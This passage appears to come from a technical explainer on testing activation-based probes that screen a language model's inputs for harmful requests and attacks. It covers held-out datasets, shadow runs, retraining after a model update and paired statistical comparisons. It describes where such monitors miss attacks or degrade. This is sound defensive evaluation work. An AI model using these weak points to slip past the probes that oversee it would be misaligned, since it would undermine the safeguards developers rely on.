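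He also suggests checking how easily a classifier can tell the datasets apart. A developer can do the same with live traffic by training a classifier to distinguish test prompts from unlabelled user requests. If the classifier is almost always right, the test set differs consistently from the traffic, and the prompts it identifies most easily may show how. If it does little better than guessing, the test set is more likely to be representative, though rare attacks could still differ.

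Left-out datasets are therefore better for rejecting probes than for predicting an error rate. A probe that misses most attacks from a new source has a known weakness, but one that catches them may still have weaknesses on live traffic. A shadow run gives much more direct evidence about false positives. There is no equally direct way to measure misses, so the developer has to combine the grid, red-teaming and labelled samples.

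### After a change of model

A probe's weights apply only to the activations of the model it was trained on. Suppose harmful requests have activations (2, 2) and harmless ones (−2, −2), and the probe adds the two numbers, giving 4 and −4. A new model might rotate every activation by 90°, so that harmful requests have activations (−2, 2) and harmless ones (2, −2). The old probe would give 0 for both. A new probe that subtracts the first number from the second would separate them as well as before.

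Smaller model updates may degrade a probe less. When He and colleagues fine-tuned a model to read ciphers, their probe still worked without retraining. But a developer cannot tell in advance whether an update is small enough for the probe to keep working. Even if the probe still scores harmful inputs above harmless ones, the old threshold may no longer separate them well.

A probe retrained for a new model may not match the old results, as the differences between models in Fomin's InjecAgent results show. Developers therefore also have to rerun the grid and reset the threshold. Anthropic's published tests of probe designs used Claude Sonnet 4, but its finished system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reads that model's activations. Cunningham and colleagues red-teamed the finished system separately and ran it in shadow on the newer model's traffic.

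Using the same test prompts before and after an update makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the old probe missed 80 of 900 attacks and the new one misses 100. With two different sets of prompts, this difference is only about 1.6 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. With the same prompts, the developer can count the verdicts that changed. If the new probe misses 30 attacks that the old one caught and catches 10 that the old one missed, the difference is

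$$\frac{30-10}{\sqrt{30+10}} \approx 3.2 \text{ standard deviations}$$

This is strong evidence that the new probe is worse on these attacks. The developer can also examine the 30 new misses before release. After many rounds of fixes, the developer will have adapted the probe to these prompts, so each retest should also include some new ones.
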